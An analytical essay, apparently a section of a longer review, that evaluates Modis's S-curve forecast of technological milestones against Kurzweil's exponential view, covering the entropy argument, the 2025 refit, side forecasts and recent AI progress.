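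Much of Kurzweil's reply is fair, but GDP and Internet use were more relevant than he suggested. Modis had chosen them because Kurzweil's own book charts both. Grötschel's example is impressive, but it concerns one kind of problem with a precisely defined answer, so it is weak evidence of how fast software improves at less clearly defined tasks. Engineers have found a successor to each computing paradigm so far, but that does not guarantee that they will find the next one in time.

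Modis had objected to using price-performance in the 2006 review. Since it is a ratio, he wrote, one should fit separate S-curves to rising performance and falling cost before dividing. This may not help his case, because a cost that falls toward zero along a logistic curve eventually shrinks by a constant factor each year. The ratio would therefore keep growing exponentially even after performance leveled off, and would stop growing only if the cost leveled off above zero.

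Kurzweil dismissed the envelope argument as irrelevant, but the physical limit he accepts is itself the ceiling of an envelope. Both men agree that computing must eventually level off, but they disagree about how high it will go first. A sevenfold rise takes about three doublings, while a trillionfold rise takes about forty.

Knowing that a ceiling exists does not help much in choosing between these figures. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers many possible ceilings for AI, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, training data and intelligence itself. He argues that growth could be exponential or faster across many orders of magnitude and still end in a plateau.

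Kurzweil's reply does not take up the milestone fit at all, neither the peak around 1990 nor the forecast for 2033.

### One quantity or two?

Modis and Kurzweil could both be right, because Modis predicted how often world-changing milestones would occur and Kurzweil predicted how much computing a dollar would buy. Suppose that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years and that each milestone takes a thousand times as much computing as the last. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so a milestone would arrive about every 20 years. If the multiple itself kept growing, milestones would come further and further apart, as Modis expects, while the computing a dollar buys would still grow exponentially, as Kurzweil expects.

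Neither of them worked out such a link. There is some evidence that advances require more research effort over time. Fisher and Severini cite an economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

Modis compared only two curves and also left out the possibility of a steady pace. Ord shows that repeated rounds of AI improvement can lead to a mathematical singularity only if the time per round shrinks toward zero fast enough. He thinks this very unlikely, because some steps, such as designing chips or training models, will always take some minimum time. If the gaps between milestones have a similar minimum, they would shrink to it and stay there. So even if Modis is right that the runaway curve is absurd, change may not slow.

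The computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who also commented on Modis's chapter, considered a third quantity, the computing and software needed for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would get that far. For him the singularity is the rise of such intelligence through technology, which need not involve a mathematical infinity or Kurzweil's merger of people and machines. An S-curve could pass the necessary level long before its ceiling, so even Modis's sevenfold rise might be enough. Vinge did not estimate that level, but he saw good progress on almost all fronts and thought that, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war, a future without a singularity might be the strangest outcome of all.

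Modis had argued in the chapter that fast calculation would not be enough for machines to replace people. Machines would also need bodies they could build and maintain, and an understanding of living things that humans do not yet have. This argument does address Vinge's question, but it does not rely on S-curves.

### Entropy and the cup of coffee

In his paper on entropy, first published in 2022, Modis offered a reason from physics why complexity must fall. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and in a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, it tends to rise until it reaches a maximum. Modis defined it as a system's information content, since a messy room takes more words to describe than a tidy one. He defined complexity as the system's capacity to incorporate information at a given time. Entropy is then what builds up as complexity acts over time, so

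complexity = dS/dt

where S is entropy and dS/dt is the rate at which it rises. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must follow a bell.

Modis said the formula follows directly from the definitions he chose. He thought it might hold more generally, but in 2026 he wrote that it "cannot be rigorously generalized in all cases" and left open whether the acceleration of history would continue.

His main support was a computer model of cream mixing into coffee. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, began with a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom. In one version, the program repeatedly swapped a neighboring pair of cream and coffee particles. In the other, the cream particles wandered independently and could share a cell. To estimate entropy, the researchers compressed an image of the grid and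 measured the file size. To estimate complexity, they blurred the image before compressing it, which removed random speckle but kept large shapes such as tendrils of cream.

Entropy rose in both versions. Complexity seemed to rise and then fall in both, but sorting the blurred image into a few shades had caused an error. When Aaronson and colleagues corrected for it, complexity rose and fell only in the version with swaps. They also showed mathematically that the other version never becomes very complex. So entropy can rise without producing much complexity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complexity is the rate at which entropy rises.

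Human society is an open system. The Earth takes in sunlight and sheds heat into space, which allows order to build up locally while entropy rises elsewhere. Modis acknowledged that the milestones describe an open system, and cited work by W. T. Grandy on the importance of the rate of change of entropy in such systems. That rate may well be important, but its importance is no reason to think it has peaked.

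The entropy argument also changes what the milestone figures mean. In 2002 Modis treated each figure as an amount added to a total that never falls. In the entropy paper, the total represents something like entropy and the same figures represent complexity itself, which therefore has to fall. The physical formula uses a rate per unit of time, while the fitted curve uses an amount per milestone.

Even if complexity must rise and fall, the coffee model can't be used to date the peak. Aaronson and colleagues found that the time to maximum complexity grew roughly in proportion to the number of particles, so complexity peaks later in a bigger cup. For the universe, they put the final state of uniform disorder about 10¹⁰⁰ years away, which leaves an enormous range of possible dates for the peak. Modis took his dates for the next two milestones from the curve he had fitted twenty years earlier.

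## How the forecast has fared since 2002

The exponential fit predicted a new milestone in 2009, while the logistic fit predicted none until 2033. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for a milestone since the Internet. By his January 2020 update, three milestones were overdue on the exponential schedule, and he could find none of them. In the entropy paper of 2022, he raised the number of missing milestones to five. He wrote that there had been many small milestones but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He concluded that complexity had reached its maximum and would soon begin to fall.

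### What the missing milestones show

The exponential fit has failed as a forecast. It predicted an endless series of milestones by about 2020, so disputes over one or two events would not change the result. Korotayev's runaway curve, which ends in 2029, has done only a little better, since it puts the next two milestones at about 2012 and 2020.

Like the logistic, two schedules without a slowdown fit the lack of a milestone between 1995 and 2022. At a steady pace of one milestone every 45 years, the next would come in 2040. If the gaps kept shrinking, but only by a quarter each time, it would come in about 2029. The lack of a milestone was therefore evidence against runaway growth that should have produced one by 2022, but very weak evidence about whether change had peaked.

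They were also weaker evidence against Kurzweil than Modis suggested. Modis attributed the exponential schedule to supporters of the singularity, but Kurzweil had rejected extending the line of milestones into the future.

Another problem is that Modis set no rule in advance for what would qualify as a milestone, and he judged the candidates himself. As he points out, people recognize great milestones quickly, so he is unlikely to have missed something enormous. That reasoning is less useful for borderline cases such as the smartphone or gene editing, where a slightly lower threshold would change the result.

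The logistic forecast for 2033 was also easy to satisfy. In 2022 Modis suggested that the milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. Something in those fields would almost certainly look important by then. For 2078 he suggested teleportation or the creation of life. He also recalled that Boyer had ended his list of milestones with two undated future entries: the devastation of other species and the environment by humans, and then human extinction. Modis thought some scientists would find these more believable for 2033 and 2078 than a technological singularity.

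### AI as the next milestone

The next milestone came sooner than Modis had forecast. In the 2025 paper, he counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet and fitted the curve again.

He now used only 14 milestones, all from human history, beginning with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. Milestones before that add so little complexity that they barely affect the fit. He kept the lists by Sagan and Boyer and one he had made with Eric Schwartz, a professor of cognitive and neural systems at Boston University. To these he added 25 milestones proposed by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. The laureates John Walker and Peter Ratcliffe and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions to his list. The total came to 128 dates.

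The new material improves the thin coverage of the twentieth century, but it is not very independent. The scientists were responding to a list Modis had drawn up, and ChatGPT learned from existing writing, which may well include earlier lists of this kind. Sagan and Boyer made their lists too early to include modern AI, so AI's place depends on the newer contributions and on Modis's own judgment.

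The date is debatable as well. Modis says he dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact significantly. But the full label of the last one is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", and social media had a large impact long before 2023. For most other clusters, he averaged the dates of the events. Averaging here might give a date of about 2015, which would cut the gap after the Internet from 28 years to 20.

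If 2023 is accepted as the date of the next milestone, the 28-year gap falls between the two forecasts of 2002. It is closer to the logistic forecast of 38 years than to the exponential forecast of 13 to 14. But 38 years was also the shortest gap the logistic curve allowed. By Modis's own measure, a 28-year gap gives the Internet a complexity of 1/28, or 0.036. That is 60 percent higher than the value for the previous milestone and a third higher than the curve's peak, so change had sped up by more than the curve allowed.

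### The refit

Adding the new point made the curve taller and its peak later. Modis fitted the curve once to all 128 dates and once to the 56 dates of events that appeared at least twice in the data. The next table compares the results with the 2002 fit. The Internet is number 13 in the new list instead of 28, so the table adds 15 to the midpoints of the new fits.

| | 2002 | 2025, all dates | 2025, repeated events |
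|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (2002 numbering) | 27.89 | 28.75 | 28.71 |
| Ceiling | 0.1375 | 0.1945 | 0.1849 |
| Height of the peak | 0.0266 | 0.0384 | 0.0375 |
| Shortest possible gap, in years | 38 | 26 | 27 |
| Next milestone, as printed | 2033 | 2052 | 2050 |

Modis called the new results largely compatible with the old ones, and wrote that the arrival of AI seemed to reinforce his 2002 conclusion that "we are sitting on top of the world". The general shape is similar, but the ceiling rose by 41 percent in the fit to all dates, and the peak moved from about 1990 to about 2015. If each new milestone can move the peak later like this, the claim that the world is at the peak is very hard to refute.

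The 2025 paper also did not test the logistic against an exponential or any other curve, as Modis had done in 2002. In the list of repeated events, the gaps from the Renaissance onward are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The last gap is much shorter than the two equal gaps before it, which on their own look like the start of a slowdown. From these five numbers alone, a reader could reasonably expect the gaps to keep shortening.

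The new forecast will also take a long time to test. A milestone in 2050 or 2052 would come 27 or 29 years after AI, close to the 28 years between the Internet and AI. The slowdown would become noticeable only in the next gap, which would last 35 or 40 years and end in 2085 or 2092.

Modis's printed forecasts do not quite match his printed curve. With the constants for all dates (steepness 0.7907, ceiling 0.1945 and midpoint 13.75), the formula gives a complexity of about 0.038 for AI and 0.030 for the next milestone. Modis lists 0.0350 and 0.0250 in both the preprint and the journal version. The constants reproduce the measured values for the Internet and nuclear energy fairly well, so the mistake is probably in the forecasts. Correcting it moves the next milestone only from 2052 to 2049, but the one after that moves from 2092 to 2082, and the fifth after AI moves from 2634 to 2434.

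Modis looked for support in population figures. On the logistic curve he fitted to world population, growth was fastest in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in complexity on his refitted curve. He noted that a newborn takes about that long to grow up and start adding complexity, though he said this did not prove a causal link. The lag depends on the refit, because the 2002 curve put the peak in complexity around 1990, seven years before the peak in population growth.

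Modis has also changed his account of where AI sits on the curve. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, an earlier version of the study, placed AI at the beginning of the downward trend. In May 2026 he placed it at the end of the maximum and called it the last steep climb. He now described the milestone method as a heuristic, not a precise measure, and said only that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing".

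### The side forecasts

Modis also made forecasts for single technologies, which are easier to check because the quantities are well defined. In 2012 he repeated his 2005 finding that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would rise little above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to grow from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years.

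All of these ceilings were too low, or appear to have been. Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92 percent and still rising. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN communications agency, estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024, or 68 percent of the world's population. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union was online, more than 60 percent of people elsewhere must have been too.

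Modis did expect a second wave of growth in poorer countries after a lull of about a decade, and he presented the 2005 projection as tentative, as Fisher and Severini acknowledge. The error is still instructive because he treated a temporary flattening as the ceiling even though he was fitting a percentage, the kind of quantity that best suits a logistic curve.

Modis expected Moore's law to level off by the late 2020s, with less than an eightfold increase in transistors per chip still to come. That date has not quite arrived. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic curve to the number of transistors on new graphics chips up to 2022 and found that growth would approach saturation only after 2035. Modis used Intel processors instead, and the 2025 result is also an extrapolation, so it does not settle whether his forecast was right.

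Modis's forecast about Microsoft Windows turned out worse. He noticed that Microsoft had replaced Windows Vista and Windows 7 sooner than Windows XP, and took this as a sign that the Windows line was 69 to 80 percent exhausted and would end by the late 2020s. On his theory, the lifetimes should have kept getting shorter. But Microsoft took more than six years to release a successor to Windows 10, compared with five for XP.

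Kurzweil's preferred measure, the computing power a dollar buys, has kept growing, though more slowly than he expected. He had put its doubling time at about one year in the early 2000s. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found that for graphics chips it doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it rose about twelvefold from 2012 to 2021. Modis had written in 2012 that an explosive-looking trend could grow further by at most a factor of 14, so this one had nearly reached his limit by 2021.

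### AI progress and the milestone count

AI has improved much faster than computing hardware. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of task that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

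AI systems have also solved famous open problems. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and co-author of the coffee study, described the release in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample in a five-page paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

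Rapid progress in AI does not by itself refute Modis's forecast, because the forecast is about the dates of milestones and his formula ignores everything that happens between them. The car and the airplane improved enormously after 1900 without creating a new milestone every few years. If AI keeps improving at its present rate and all of it counts as one milestone, the formula will still show a slowdown, because it assigns less complexity to a milestone the longer that milestone goes without a successor. *Halfway to the Singularity (2025)* also cautions that progress can keep accelerating only if capabilities grow faster than the difficulty of each further advance.

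On the other hand, counting one more milestone could overturn the forecast. If AI's mathematical discoveries, or its growing share of AI research, were counted as a new milestone dated 2026, the gap after AI would be three years. AI's complexity would then be 1/3, or 0.33, roughly nine times the forecast of 0.035 to 0.036. The gap would be about a ninth as long as the one before it, while no gap since the invention of writing has been less than a quarter as long as the one before. The logistic would need a far higher ceiling and a later peak to fit.

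Modis would probably group the events of 2026 with those of 2023, as he grouped the atomic bomb with Sputnik. This seems reasonable, because both years' events are part of the same development. But a historian in 2100 might treat the Internet and AI as a single digital revolution, dated to perhaps 2010. The gap after 1950 would then be 60 years, longer than the 50 before it, and the data would show a slowdown. Whether the data show a slowdown therefore depends on how finely one divides the events.

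### Other forecasts of a slowdown

Modis cites Magee and Devezas's 2011 paper, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?*, as corroboration. By his account, they studied profound changes in society over shorter periods than he did and also pointed to a decline. Agreement from separate research lends the forecast some support, but a 2011 paper can't show how it fared after 2011. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also predicts that the acceleration will not continue, and draws the same analogy with world population as Korotayev.

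More recently, Jin and colleagues counted notable AI systems released since 1950 and fitted the total with three overlapping logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research. In this model, the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another wave. A separate fit to the number of AI papers also put the fastest growth near 2024. Jin and colleagues concluded that a technological singularity, by which they mean AI that sets off an explosion in its own intelligence, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

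The number of systems or papers is a poor guide to what AI can do, since developers could release fewer models while each became far more capable. The midpoint also falls just after the data end, in 2023, as Modis's peaks fall near the end of his lists.

Jin and colleagues compared the curves using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra constants, so lower scores are better. For the total number of systems, the simple exponential scored 444 and a single logistic 371. The three-wave model, a series of S-curves, did far better, at 168.6. But a curve whose growth rate becomes infinite at a finite date, best known from the study of financial bubbles, scored 168.9. The data therefore provide almost no basis for choosing between a series of S-curves and runaway growth.
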